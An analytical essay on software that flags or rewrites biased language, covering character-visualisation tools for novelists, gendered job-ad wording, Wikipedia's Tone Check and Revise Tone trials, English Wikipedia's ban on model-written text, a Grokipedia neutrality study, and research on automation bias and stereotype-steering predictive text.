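Here tf(w, e) is the number of times the word w goes with the character or group e, and df(w) is the number of times w occurs in the whole story. If the story uses "beautiful" ten times, eight of them for Aurora, the weight is 8/10, or 0.8. If "drowsy" occurs only once, also for Aurora, its weight is 1, so it ranks above "beautiful" although the writer learns much less from it about how the story portrays her.

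The word lists for *Anna Karenina* seem to have this problem. Besides "charming" and "helpless," Dolly's list includes "green" and "wide." Vronsky's includes "about," which probably comes from a phrase such as "was about to." "Silent," "satisfied" and "humiliating" appear on both lists. Someone who expects to find a stereotype will notice "charming" and "helpless" and may overlook the words Dolly shares with Vronsky.

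### Why changing single sentences isn't enough

Suppose the writer decides that Aurora should matter more. The sentences about the prince aren't biased, so a program that rewrites one sentence at a time has nothing to correct. Rewording the sentences about Aurora wouldn't help much either, because she spends a hundred years asleep. The writer could shorten the prince's journey, tell part of the story through her dreams, or give her a decision to make after she wakes. Any of these changes the plot and may affect other scenes. For example, if Aurora turns the prince down, the writer has to cut the wedding.

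A novel might describe women's looks 40 times and men's looks five times, though each of the 40 descriptions may be fine on its own. A rewriter that processes one sentence at a time can't take into account how many others there are, so it will tend to keep or remove nearly all of them. Based on the rest of the book, the writer might keep 15, including those by a vain narrator, and add some about the men.

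A current language model that reads the whole novel could plan changes like these, but it would be inventing scenes. A novelist checking whether the women in a draft have enough to do may not want help writing it.

### Evidence from writers

The researchers tested DramatVis Personae on 11 people with some experience of creative writing. They used two new short stories, "A Kiss of Ice" and "The Prisoners," whose writers they had asked to include a few stereotypes. Each participant read one story with the full program and the other with a plain text editor and a list of the characters' identities, then answered seven multiple-choice questions about each story. The table shows the average difference the full program made.

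| Measure | "A Kiss of Ice" | "The Prisoners" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +32 percentage points | +38 percentage points |
| Time to answer | −1.4 minutes | −1.2 minutes |
| Perceived workload | −5.7 points | −14.8 points |

These are large gains in accuracy, but many of the questions were easy to answer from the charts. One question was which character had the least presence in the story, which the timeline shows directly. Another was how the story portrayed its female characters. That takes more judgment, and the researchers decided on the correct answer, which the stories' writers confirmed. The experiment shows that people can read the charts and that counting by hand is slow and unreliable, but it didn't test whether writers would recognize or fix bias in their own drafts. The researchers considered having participants write something new, but thought people would be uncomfortable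 looking for bias in their own work in front of an observer.

The follow-up study *Portrayal* (Hoque, Kraus and colleagues, 2023) tested a program in conditions closer to normal use. This program also charts what characters do and say and which emotions they show. Twelve creative writers and literary scholars used it independently for a week, and the eight who wrote fiction each analyzed an unpublished draft.

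Some of the writers found things they hadn't noticed. One learned that the lead character had too little dialogue compared with a supporting character. Another saw only two adjectives for a character and concluded that she was underdeveloped. Four participants saw the program as a way to notice unintended favoritism toward a group of characters. One of them said they didn't think while writing about whether their female characters had "enough space for expression", but could check afterwards.

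These findings come from interviews, and nobody compared the drafts before and after. Two participants asked for a feature to compare versions of a story, which would also have made such a test easier. Hoque and Elmqvist argue in *Augmenting Human-AI Co-Writing with Interactive Visualization* that charts could help writers keep their autonomy and sense of ownership when working with AI, but acknowledge that they haven't properly evaluated this.

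### Why the designers didn't automate the changes

Ghai, who helped design DramatVis Personae, also decided against automatic editing for FairText, the proposed assistant for everyday writing. The 2022 paper and Ghai's 2023 thesis give two kinds of reasons against automatic editing, only one of which better technology would remove.

Two of the reasons concern the software. Ghai wrote that language technology was not advanced enough to identify every biased passage precisely and find the best replacement, and that the models might have gender biases of their own. The first reason is much weaker now, because current language models can suggest wording that fits the sentence. But they still tend to change too much, and a model can write fluently and still be biased. Developers can at least test for both problems and try to reduce them.

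The other reasons would apply to a perfect editor too:

- **The writer's purpose.** A novelist may need a stereotype for the plot, or may be writing about discrimination. Removing the offensive words could then defeat the purpose of the book.
- **Changing standards.** A group may come to reject a term that it accepts today. Better software can apply a new standard faster, but people still have to decide what it is.
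- **Lack of research.** Hoque, Ghai and Elmqvist worried that writers would rely on suggested changes to portray cultures they hadn't made an effort to learn about. A better rewriter would make this more tempting, because the result would look more convincing.
- **Self-awareness.** Ghai thought that automatic edits might keep writers from noticing their own biases.

The first of these is the strongest for fiction, but it matters much less for everyday writing, because few people who write "mankind" in an email have an artistic reason for it. Even in fiction, a writer can now tell a language model that the narrator is meant to be a bigot, which should prevent many unwanted changes if the writer already knows what they want the book to do.

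The lasting reason for FairText to leave the wording to the writer is therefore self-awareness, which is plausible but untested. The thesis describes a prototype and a planned user study but reports no results. A writer who accepts every suggestion without thinking probably won't learn much. Ghai also planned an experiment that would use FairText as an end-to-end rewriter. He would run a large collection of texts through it as if a writer had accepted every recommendation, then check whether language software trained on the result was less biased.

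### Highlighters for job advertisements

Simpler tools highlight individual words and offer alternatives. Ghai mentions Microsoft Word, which can flag gendered words such as "mankind," and Textio, a commercial assistant that suggests changes to job advertisements. Job advertisements suit this kind of tool because they are short and have a clear purpose, and an employer who wants more women to apply has a practical reason to care about the wording.

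American newspapers used to list jobs for men and women in separate columns, but had stopped by 1973. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) investigated whether wording now has a similar but subtler effect. They compiled lists of words that people associate with men, such as "competitive" and "dominant," and with women, such as "support" and "understand," and counted them in two sets of Canadian advertisements.

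| Advertisements | Masculine words, male-dominated fields | Masculine words, female-dominated fields |
|---|---|---|
| 493 from two job websites | 0.97% | 0.70% |
| 3,640 for university students | 1.12% | 0.91% |

The difference is statistically clear but small, about half a word in a 200-word advertisement. Feminine words were about equally common in both kinds of field.

The researchers then wrote masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six jobs. The masculine advertisement for a nurse promised "superior medical treatment," and the feminine one health care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients." In one experiment, 43 students estimated that women held 43% of the jobs with masculine wording and 49% of those with feminine wording. In later experiments, women found the jobs with masculine wording less appealing, apparently because they expected not to belong there and not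 because they doubted their skills.

When the researchers asked the 43 students what had affected their impressions, nobody mentioned the wording. That is a good argument for a highlighter, since an employer may be just as unaware of these words.

But these experiments don't show that editing a real advertisement changes who applies. The masculine test advertisements contained 8.4% masculine words and no feminine ones, whereas real advertisements contained about 1% masculine words, so replacing a single "competitive" would probably have a much smaller effect. The students also only rated how appealing the jobs were, while real job seekers have to consider pay and location too. A direct test would publish the same vacancy in two versions, show each job seeker one at random, and count the applications from women and men.

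Such a test should count both the women and the men who apply. *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality* (Gaucher, 2010) reports that men preferred jobs with masculine wording to those with feminine wording. So if an employer switched to feminine wording, the share of women among applicants could rise partly because fewer men applied.

A word list also has no information about what the job involves. Gaucher and colleagues give "analyze markets" as an example of masculine phrasing and "understanding markets" as a more neutral alternative, but an employer who needs a data analyst can hardly avoid the word "analyze."

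The right change can depend on the kind of document. Gaucher and colleagues cite a study of reference letters for university jobs. The letters described women as more communal and less assertive than men, and candidates whose letters contained more communal traits were less likely to be hired. Replacing "ambitious" with "supportive" might therefore make a job advertisement more welcoming to women but make a woman's reference letter less effective.

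### Where these tools fail

The most basic failure is missing a character. When three writers tried an early version of DramatVis Personae, it didn't recognize an animal character in one story and missed several mentions of a character in another. The designers then let writers add characters by hand. This helps when a character is missing altogether, but a writer may not notice missing mentions, such as when a row on the timeline has 50 marks instead of 60.

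For Portrayal, Hoque and colleagues compared three coreference programs on ten books. The one used in DramatVis Personae made the most errors, averaging five, compared with 1.5 for the best. They chose the best one but still had its results checked by hand. DramatVis Personae also analyzes each paragraph separately, on the assumption that writers usually name a character again in a new paragraph. Writers confirmed this, but dialogue often contains short paragraphs such as "She laughed," and the software can't identify who laughed from those words alone.

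Current language models would probably make fewer of these errors. But Ghai warns that software that recognizes names can work less well for minority groups, so the remaining errors may still be uneven. If a program recognized "Emily" more reliably than "Nkechi," the timeline would make Nkechi's part look smaller than it was, and the writer might add scenes that the book didn't need. Ghai saw no sign of this problem in the tests of DramatVis Personae.

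A correct count of a character's mentions can still mislead. In one chapter of Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, Mr. Elliot is mentioned often but never speaks, because Anne Elliot and Mrs. Smith are discussing his past. Portrayal's chart of direct speech shows this, but DramatVis Personae has no such chart, so he would look prominent. DramatVis Personae's chart of who meets whom hides pairs that share fewer than five sentences, so it can make minor characters look isolated, and these are often the characters a writer is worried about.

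An imbalance may also be justified. *Visualising Male and Female Representation in Text*, which describes an app for people who write speeches and sermons, explains that the app isn't meant to force a perfect balance, since a text about a woman may well have more sentences about women.

Using the charts also takes work. The writers in the first trial needed a few minutes to correct the characters and assign identities, and a long novel would take longer. Comparing the words for each pair of characters is slower still, because a novel with 30 characters has 435 pairs. After the trial, the designers added a notification that lists the ten pairs whose words differ most. This saves time, but it also directs writers to particular pairs, which is a small step toward the flags the designers had wanted to avoid.

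Some biases never appear on the charts. A book without disabled characters has no row for them, so the timeline shows no gap. For *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, the software could list the adjectives used for Mr. Yunioshi, but it has no data on how often other Western books portray East Asian characters as grumpy. A sensitivity reader might recognize the stereotype at once, and the designers stress that their program isn't meant to replace such readers.

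The writer may also look at a chart and see nothing wrong. The designers acknowledge that someone unwilling to examine their own work can keep writing harmful stereotypes, and that the program can't correct this. A willing writer can miss them too, if "charming" and "helpless" seem like natural ways to describe a woman. For another tool in the thesis, which removes bias from tables of data, Ghai recommends choosing a user that most of the affected people trust, and checking the system's logs if someone misuses it. A newspaper could follow this advice when it assigns an editor to review flagged articles, but novelists who use DramatVis Personae are usually reviewing their own work.

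## Wikipedia as a test of both approaches

On Wikipedia, other volunteers review new text and can undo ("revert") edits they disagree with, so researchers can count how many edits survive with a tool and without it. By contrast, novelists who study their own drafts with DramatVis Personae may never find out whether a change was an improvement. Wikipedia also has experience with both kinds of software. Its newer tools for newcomers only flag wording, while its English edition prohibits editors from using language models to rewrite articles. Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia, has a language model write everything.

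### How Tone Check works

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, built Tone Check because newcomers often write in a promotional tone without realizing that this is a problem. According to the project's planning page, *Tone Check*, 56% of new-content edits by inexperienced contributors contained "peacock words" such as "iconic," which praise a subject without informing the reader. Other editors reverted 22% of these edits, compared with about 15% of edits without such words.

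A word list wouldn't have been enough, because by these figures it would have flagged more than half of all newcomers' additions, most of which other editors let stand. The Foundation instead trained a classifier based on BERT, the language model that Pryzant and colleagues also used. BERT is tiny by current standards and suited to scoring text rather than writing it.

The program's source code, the Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js*, and the notes of its designers describe these steps:

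1. A contributor adds text to an article. The software sends the new passage to the classifier, along with the article's title and language. By default, it ignores quotations.
2. The classifier returns a probability that the tone is a problem. If this is at least 0.8, a card appears next to the passage. Each Wikipedia can choose a different threshold.
3. The card has the title "Revise tone?" and the message "Other users often revise this kind of wording, saying the tone is unbalanced." It also has a link to a page about neutrality and a note that a BERT model identified the passage. It doesn't single out a word or suggest a new one.
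4. The contributor can choose to revise or decline. Those who revise rewrite the passage themselves and can have the classifier check the new version. Those who decline give a reason: the wording is appropriate, they are uncertain, or something else. The software thanks them in both cases.
5. If a contributor chose to revise but the passage still scores above the threshold, the card appears again before publication.

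The classifier receives neither the sources nor the rest of the article, so it would miss a fact such as the treasurer's conviction for embezzlement. The contributor, who presumably has the source at hand, can publish the sentence unchanged. An end-to-end rewriter with the same limited input would have changed it.

The Foundation's staff discussed at length how to word the card. One developer wanted it to make clear that the flag was an inference from other users' past judgments, and that Wikipedia as an institution didn't endorse those judgments. The final message conveys the first point but not really the second. The model learned from what users of several Wikipedias had revised, so it doesn't directly apply any one Wikipedia's neutrality policy (ppelberg, 2025, *Define Tone Check card/hint copy and calls to action*). For this reason, the team removed the link to the policy for a while,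 then added one to a more general page.

Tone Check's standard for bias is therefore much like that of Pryzant's rewriter, since both come from past editors' decisions. But Tone Check's users can overrule it one passage at a time, and a community can adjust the threshold for everybody, although it can't easily change what the classifier has learned. The model supports 17 languages, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* proposes collecting about 1,000 labeled samples for each new one, partly because every Wikipedia has its own rules on biased language. Editions with detailed written policies would find this easier, so small ones may have to wait or accept a standard that larger ones set.

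### Early results from three Wikipedias

The trial began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Some contributors could see the card, and a control group could not. The software still recorded which of the control group's edits would have triggered the card. This matters because edits with a promotional tone are reverted more often anyway, so comparing flagged edits with all others would have made the card look harmful.

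The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* set out in advance what the team would do after each result, which makes it harder to explain away a disappointing one. The team would pause the rollout if the share of edits that people finished fell by 20% or more, or if reverts or blocked accounts increased. It would also pause if the card had no effect, and try to find out why. It would go ahead if more of the edits were free of biased language and lasted for 48 hours.

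The following early data cover September 8 to 22, 2025, and come from the Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025):

| Measure | Early result |
|---|---|
| Published edits with new content in which the card appeared | 125 of 1,377 (9%) |
| Share of those with at least one dismissal | 57% (desktop 63.8%, mobile 39%) |
| Edits that people completed | 66.7%, compared with 68.3% in the control group |
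| Change in the revert rate, desktop | −5.3% |
| Change in the revert rate, mobile | −19% |
| Contributors blocked after publishing an edit in which the card appeared | Under 1% |

The completion rate is the most reassuring of these results. The drop was small and well below the team's limit of 20%, even though a card that questions a newcomer's wording could easily drive people away.

The dismissals are harder to interpret. Some contributors probably used the button as intended, to dismiss a mistaken flag, while others may have wanted to keep a slogan for their employer. The share of dismissals doesn't show how many people had each motive, and the reasons they give may not either, because someone promoting a company can also claim that the wording is appropriate. It's also unclear why people dismissed the card much more often on desktop computers than on phones. The Foundation planned to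 compare the two groups' reasons.

The changes in the revert rate are based on very few edits. Judging by the percentages for desktop and mobile, only about 25 to 35 of the 125 edits came from mobile devices. If editors normally revert around a fifth of such edits, they would revert five to seven of these, and a 19% drop would mean about one fewer revert. The Foundation also noted that many of the findings needed more data to establish statistical significance.

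The team considered lowering the threshold so that the card would appear more often, but decided against it, partly because changing it mid-trial would have made the results harder to interpret.

The Wikimedia Foundation finished analyzing the full trial in February 2026. It has since made Tone Check the default for newcomers on the three Wikipedias, as planned in *Define and announce plan to deploy Tone Check as a default-on*. Given the rules the Foundation had set for itself, this suggests the later data were at least not alarming. But the two-week figures are too uncertain to show how much the card helps.

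### Who chooses to revise

In the early result that looks most impressive, edits that contributors revised after seeing the card were reverted at almost half the rate of comparable edits in the control group. But contributors chose whether to revise, and those who did may have been better editors to begin with, so the result doesn't show that revising itself halves the risk of a revert.

Suppose the card appears in 100 edits. Careful contributors wrote 50 of them, and other editors would revert 10% of these with or without the card. Careless contributors wrote the other 50, which have a revert rate of 30%. Now suppose all the careful contributors revise their wording, all the careless ones dismiss the card, and the revisions don't affect whether editors revert an edit. The revised edits have a revert rate of 10%, while the control group, which contains both kinds of contributors, has a rate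 of 20%, so revising seems to halve the rate even though it had no effect.

It is fair to compare everyone who saw the card with everyone in the control group who would have seen it, because the contributors didn't choose their group. In the example, both rates are 20%, which correctly shows that the card did nothing. In the real trial, this comparison gives the drops of 5.3% and 19%.

The trial's figures are weak evidence of such a difference between people. On desktop, about 36% of the edits included no dismissal. If those edits had half the usual revert rate and the rest had the usual rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about 18%. It fell by only 5.3%, so the edits with a dismissal seem to have had a higher revert rate than the control group. Many of the people who dismissed the card may have been writing edits that would have been reverted anyway. With so few edits, this difference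 could also be due to chance.

Revising may still help. To measure its effect directly, the Foundation could show experienced editors the passage before and after revision, without telling them which is which, and ask which version is more neutral.

### Fewer reverts and subtler bias

A drop in reverts also doesn't prove that the text became more neutral, since editors revert for many other reasons, such as a missing source. While planning the trial, the Wikimedia Foundation wrote that without a separate way to detect biased tone at scale, it could conclude only that people's edits had become more or less likely to be reverted.

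A more worrying possibility is that Tone Check could push people from obvious peacock words toward subtler bias. About 15 experienced volunteers from English Wikipedia raised this concern with the Foundation's staff in June 2025, according to the notes in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Editing team/Community Conversations*. Someone paid to promote a singer might replace "iconic" with "widely regarded as influential," see the card disappear, and publish a sentence that is just as promotional but easier to miss. In the trial, this edit would count as a success if nobody reverted it.

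The volunteers also pointed out that promotional language often leads them to people with a conflict of interest, whose other edits may have worse problems, such as omitting a scandal. If these people learn from Tone Check to write more neutrally, volunteers may find fewer of them.

Automatic rewriting would make this problem worse, because the promoter wouldn't even need to try different words. With Tone Check, the Foundation can take steps against it. People in the discussion suggested attaching a hidden tag to edits that trigger the card, limiting how often one person can use it, and turning it off for articles that attract promoters. A tag would be especially useful because reviewers could look at just the edits in which somebody had tried several wordings. But it would also put extra suspicion on honest newcomers who follow the card's advice.

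### Revise Tone

Tone Check examines text that a contributor is about to publish. Revise Tone applies the same classifier to existing articles. It offers newcomers an article with a highlighted passage that may not sound encyclopedic. Like Tone Check, it supplies no wording, so the newcomers decide whether and how to rewrite the passage.

Before building the tool, the Foundation tested the idea on a few newcomers, who read an article about dolphins that contained the word "great." Only one of them identified the word as a problem. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Improve Tone*, the others thought first of checking facts, making the text easier to read or adding pictures. Two described neutrality as clear and concise writing without exaggeration, and two as avoiding promotional language or opinions. After a short tutorial, three felt more confident about spotting a problem. Because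 people can't fix a problem they don't notice, the test supports the case for flags, though the sample was tiny.

The full experiment began on March 31, 2026, on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, where half of the users could get the new task. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that newcomers' completion rates were 38.7% higher than with the usual Copyedit task, which involves correcting an article's language, and that edit quality didn't fall. The test ended on July 9, and everyone on these four Wikipedias can now use Revise Tone.

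The increase is probably real, but the team published its results as soon as they reached statistical significance, and stopping then tends to exaggerate an effect unless the analysis allows for it. It's also unclear how much of the increase is due to tone. Highlighting a spelling error might have worked equally well, because a newcomer shown one passage has a small, definite job, while someone asked to copyedit an article may have to find the mistakes first.

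The finding of "no drop in quality" also rests on a narrow measure. The experiment's plan, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics*, counts an edit as constructive if nobody reverts it within 48 hours. By that measure, newcomers did as well at revising tone as at copyediting, which is encouraging because revising tone is arguably harder. But nobody has shown that the articles became more neutral. Deleting one harmless adjective would count as a success, as would a bad change that nobody reverted because few people read the article.

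Tone Check and Revise Tone also differ in who reviews the text. The person who sees a Tone Check card has just written the passage and usually knows what the source says. A newcomer using Revise Tone is judging somebody else's sentence, perhaps on an unfamiliar subject, and may change a correct verb without checking the source. Leaving the decision to a person helps most when that person knows the facts or is willing to check them.

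### The English Wikipedia's rule against model-written text

While the Foundation was testing these tools, volunteers on English Wikipedia were deciding how to handle text from large language models. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, they accepted a new rule on March 20, 2026. It prohibits using such models "to generate or rewrite article content," with some exceptions, because the resulting text often violates the site's core policies. An earlier rule covered only new articles that a model wrote from scratch.

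Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. That is a small number for a site of Wikipedia's size, but its editors normally settle such questions through discussion and consensus, so vote counts matter less than in an election.

In practice, the rule separates the uses of a language model roughly as follows:

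| Use | Status on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Writing an article | Prohibited |
| Rewriting other people's text to make it neutral | Prohibited |
| Suggesting refinements to an editor's own writing | Allowed after human review, if the model adds no content of its own |
| Translating from another language's Wikipedia | Allowed as an exception |
| Flagging a passage, as Tone Check does | Outside the rule, because the model writes nothing |

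The rule also warns that a model may change a text's meaning when someone asks it only to improve the language. The Michigan researchers found the same problem when GPT-4 turned a definite reason into a guess.

Under the rule in the second row, an editor who finds a biased paragraph by somebody else can't publish a model's rewrite of it, even after checking every word, because the exception for refinements covers only the editor's own writing. A reasonable argument for this distinction is that people know what they meant and are more likely to notice if a model has changed it. But the rule has no exception for an editor who has read all the sources and may be a better judge of the paragraph than the person who wrote it.

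The rule's supporters were mainly worried about how much text language models could produce, so the rule doesn't show that the models are bad at neutral writing. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed it, told Adair that an AI agent could run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Even a rewriter that removed bias perfectly would worry volunteers if it changed thousands of articles overnight, because somebody would have to check the changes.

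Editors also disagreed about how far the rule should go. Barkeep49, an influential editor, praised it for recognizing that language models have some uses while keeping the writing human. David Lovett, another veteran, liked its spirit but didn't think it was strict enough. Neither position depends only on accuracy. Barkeep49 told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content, and this would still be true if the models improved.

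The rule is hard to enforce because an editor can copy a model's wording without telling anyone. In September 2026, English Wikipedia began showing a warning when someone pastes text that still contains hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning will catch careless people, but not those who remove the data or retype the text. Like Tone Check, it alerts a person to a possible problem and relies on them to respond honestly.

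### Grokipedia

xAI released Grokipedia in late 2025, partly as an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia, which critics had accused of favoring the left. Its language model, Grok, writes the articles, some of which began as adapted copies of Wikipedia's. Soon after the launch, xAI let readers suggest corrections, with Grok deciding whether to make them. That reverses the roles in Tone Check, where the software makes a suggestion and a person decides.

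A study from July 2026 tested whether Grokipedia is more neutral than Wikipedia. The researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles, each pair covering the same member of government in both encyclopedias. They had four language models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) judge how neutral the articles were, and compared the results with experts' coding of the politicians' positions on nine dimensions of ideology.

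All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias portrayed politicians favorably overall, but Grokipedia was more favorable to those on the economic right and less favorable to socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia favored the socially liberal. These results give some support to critics of both encyclopedias.

Comparing two encyclopedias' articles about the same person is a sensible method because the person's record can't explain why one article is more favorable than the other. It could if the articles were about different people, since even without bias, a politician who has gone to prison for corruption should have a less flattering article than one who hasn't. But a difference between two articles doesn't show which is closer to neutral, so the researchers depended on the judges for that.

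The Michigan experiment and the rewritten crime reports showed that language models are questionable judges of bias. The four judges may well have done better, because those tests used older models and a whole article gives a judge more evidence than one sentence. Still, the problem concerned the study's researchers enough that they looked for patterns in the judgments.

Grok also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, which is evidence against the idea that models prefer text they wrote. If Grok does prefer its own writing, the difference between the encyclopedias was large enough to outweigh that preference.

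A shared bias would be harder to detect. Suppose each of the four models used as judges has a 30% chance of being wrong about which encyclopedia is more neutral. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same mistake for the same reason, the chance is close to 30%, and asking four models is hardly better than asking one.

Developers have trained nearly all large language models on Wikipedia, so the models may have learned from it what a neutral encyclopedia article looks like. They could then rate Grokipedia lower partly because it sounds different. Grok would have this bias too, so its verdict doesn't rule the bias out.

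Researchers could remove the encyclopedias' names from a sample of the pairs and ask readers from the left and the right whether each article treats the politician fairly, much as Stray and colleagues did with answers about divisive issues. If readers on both sides agreed with the models, the result would be much stronger. The researchers would also need someone to check the facts.

### Comparing the two encyclopedias

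Even if Wikipedia is more neutral, the study doesn't show that keeping people in charge is the reason, because the encyclopedias differ in many other ways. Wikipedia's volunteers have spent more than 20 years arguing about its articles, while Grokipedia is new. One company chose Grokipedia's model and instructions, so its slant may come from those choices rather than from automatic writing itself. Tone Check can't explain the gap, because it appeared in about 0.1% of all attempts to edit three Wikipedias during the early weeks of its trial.

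Grokipedia's model also chooses what to include in an article, not just how to word it, so it isn't a rewriter. Most text de-biasing tools try to remove only loaded language, and a study that rates whole articles can't easily separate loaded language from bias in the selection of facts.

The study does refute the simpler claim that an encyclopedia becomes neutral once people stop writing it. Somebody still has to choose the standard. On Wikipedia, readers can look up who changed a sentence, read the arguments about it, and join in if they disagree. Grokipedia's readers can suggest a change, but a model decides whether to accept it, using a standard they had no part in setting.

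Researchers could compare the two approaches much more directly by collecting new passages that Tone Check flags and assigning each one at random to one of three treatments. In the first, the contributor sees only the card. In the second, the card also contains wording from a current language model, which the contributor can accept, change or reject. In the third, the model rewrites the passage alone. Editors with access to the sources would then check the facts, and readers with different political views would rate the tone, without knowing who had written which version. English Wikipedia's rule would keep the model's rewrites out of its articles, but the researchers could use copies of the passages outside the site. The second treatment would be the most informative, because it would show whether contributors still make their own decisions when they can accept a fluent replacement with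 one click.

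## How a tool's suggestions influence the person who reviews them

A reviewer who can accept a fluent replacement with one click may approve it without judging it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If reviewers are prone to it, a human-in-the-loop tool works much like an end-to-end rewriter, although the reviewer takes the blame for the tool's mistakes.

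Acceptance rates don't show whether reviewers are really deciding, because most of the suggestions may be good. Rejection rates don't show this either, and neither do the many dismissals of Tone Check's card. A better test is to mix good suggestions with bad ones and see whether reviewers treat them differently.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran such a test with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had the model make four of them bad. One, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to briefly explain each decision.

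| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Someone who accepted everything would have a difference of zero. By this measure, the first group's decisions depended only slightly on whether a suggestion was good. About 31% of that group accepted all eight suggestions, and their median time was 53 seconds, less than seven seconds each.

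Students doing a class exercise may care less than an editor who is responsible for an article. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Professional editors may therefore be less prone to automation bias than students, at least on subjects they know.

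Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Reviewers of rewritten text probably have a similar weakness. They can easily spot a misspelled name, but they won't notice that "may" has become "can" unless they compare the rewrite with the original.

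About 1,200 of these people had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those with favorable views of AI missed more of the errors than the skeptics did, although the skeptics also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Choosing reviewers carefully may therefore help a publisher more than offering them bonuses for accuracy.

### How a tool steers its reviewer

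When an editor reviews a sentence such as "The minister finally admitted that the scheme had failed," a tool can influence the editor's decision before the editor accepts any of its suggestions.

Editors may overlook biased wording that a tool doesn't flag. If it flags only "finally," the editor will think about that word and may leave "admitted" alone. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice what the AI missed. Tao's flawed suggestions tested only for errors of commission. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) cites research in which a commercial tool, Microsoft's inclusivity checker, failed to flag common slurs against LGBTQ people as sexual orientation bias. Most editors would notice a slur anyway, but they might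 not notice that an article leaves out one side's reply.

The wording a tool offers first can influence the reviewer because people tend to judge later options against the first one they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the tool suggests "conceded" in a sentence about a minister and a failure, the editor may ask whether it is milder than "admitted" and forget to check whether the minister had ever denied the failure. Position can also matter. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries at the top of a results page shifted readers' attitudes more than summaries in the middle, though not their support for policies. This evidence is only suggestive for rewriting tools, because a search page differs from a list of replacement words.

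"This word is biased" sounds more certain than "Other users often revise this kind of wording" and leaves less room for disagreement. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), earlier research shows that people often respond better to optional phrasing than to orders. Optional phrasing could therefore make a bad suggestion easier to accept. The speed at which text appears also affects how people see it. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people AI text that appeared at different speeds. Participants rated its quality highest at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read. The study found no effect on their willingness to adopt the tool and didn't test whether they accepted more of its text.

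Fatigue may affect how strongly a tool's suggestions influence a reviewer. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that anchoring gets stronger when people have little time. Their participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, which could reflect fatigue, practice or both. They checked only ten tables, and Tao's students checked only eight suggestions. An editor who sees hundreds of flags a day may well do worse.

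### Predictive text and stereotypes in stories

A reviewer's own biases also affect which suggestions they accept. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) analyzed stories that 414 people typed on their phones. Each person continued seven openings, such as "In the first 100 days, the new president was determined to focus." The keyboard offered up to three next words to 340 people, while the other 74 wrote without suggestions.

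The researchers instructed a language model to favor a stereotype in some stories and its opposite in others. For the president, it might suggest "he" or a man's name in one story and "she" or a woman's name in another. The same person could get both kinds of suggestions, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. A second model then identified the characters' genders, and its answers agreed well with human annotators' answers.

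The table shows how many stereotypical characters people wrote for each anti-stereotypical one. The stereotype is a man for the first three characters and a spouse of the other sex for the weddings.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
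| Person marrying Joe | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Person marrying Sherry | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Anti-stereotypical suggestions influenced what people wrote, but stereotypical characters remained more common in every case. When the model suggested a woman as president, people wrote significantly fewer male presidents than people who saw no suggestions. The increase in female presidents was not quite statistically significant, and men still outnumbered women by more than two to one. Many writers never specified the president's gender. Writers more often rejected words that would have made the president a woman than words that would have made the president a man.

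Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference to the characters' genders, probably in part because people wrote mostly stereotypical characters without any help.

These writers did not accept every suggestion. The model also suggested a threatening president in 162 stories, but only 8 of those stories contained one. The writers' own decisions reversed part of what an anti-stereotypical tool was meant to achieve. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested male and female detectives equally often, only about 25.5% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, the actual share of women among American detectives in 2023, the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time.

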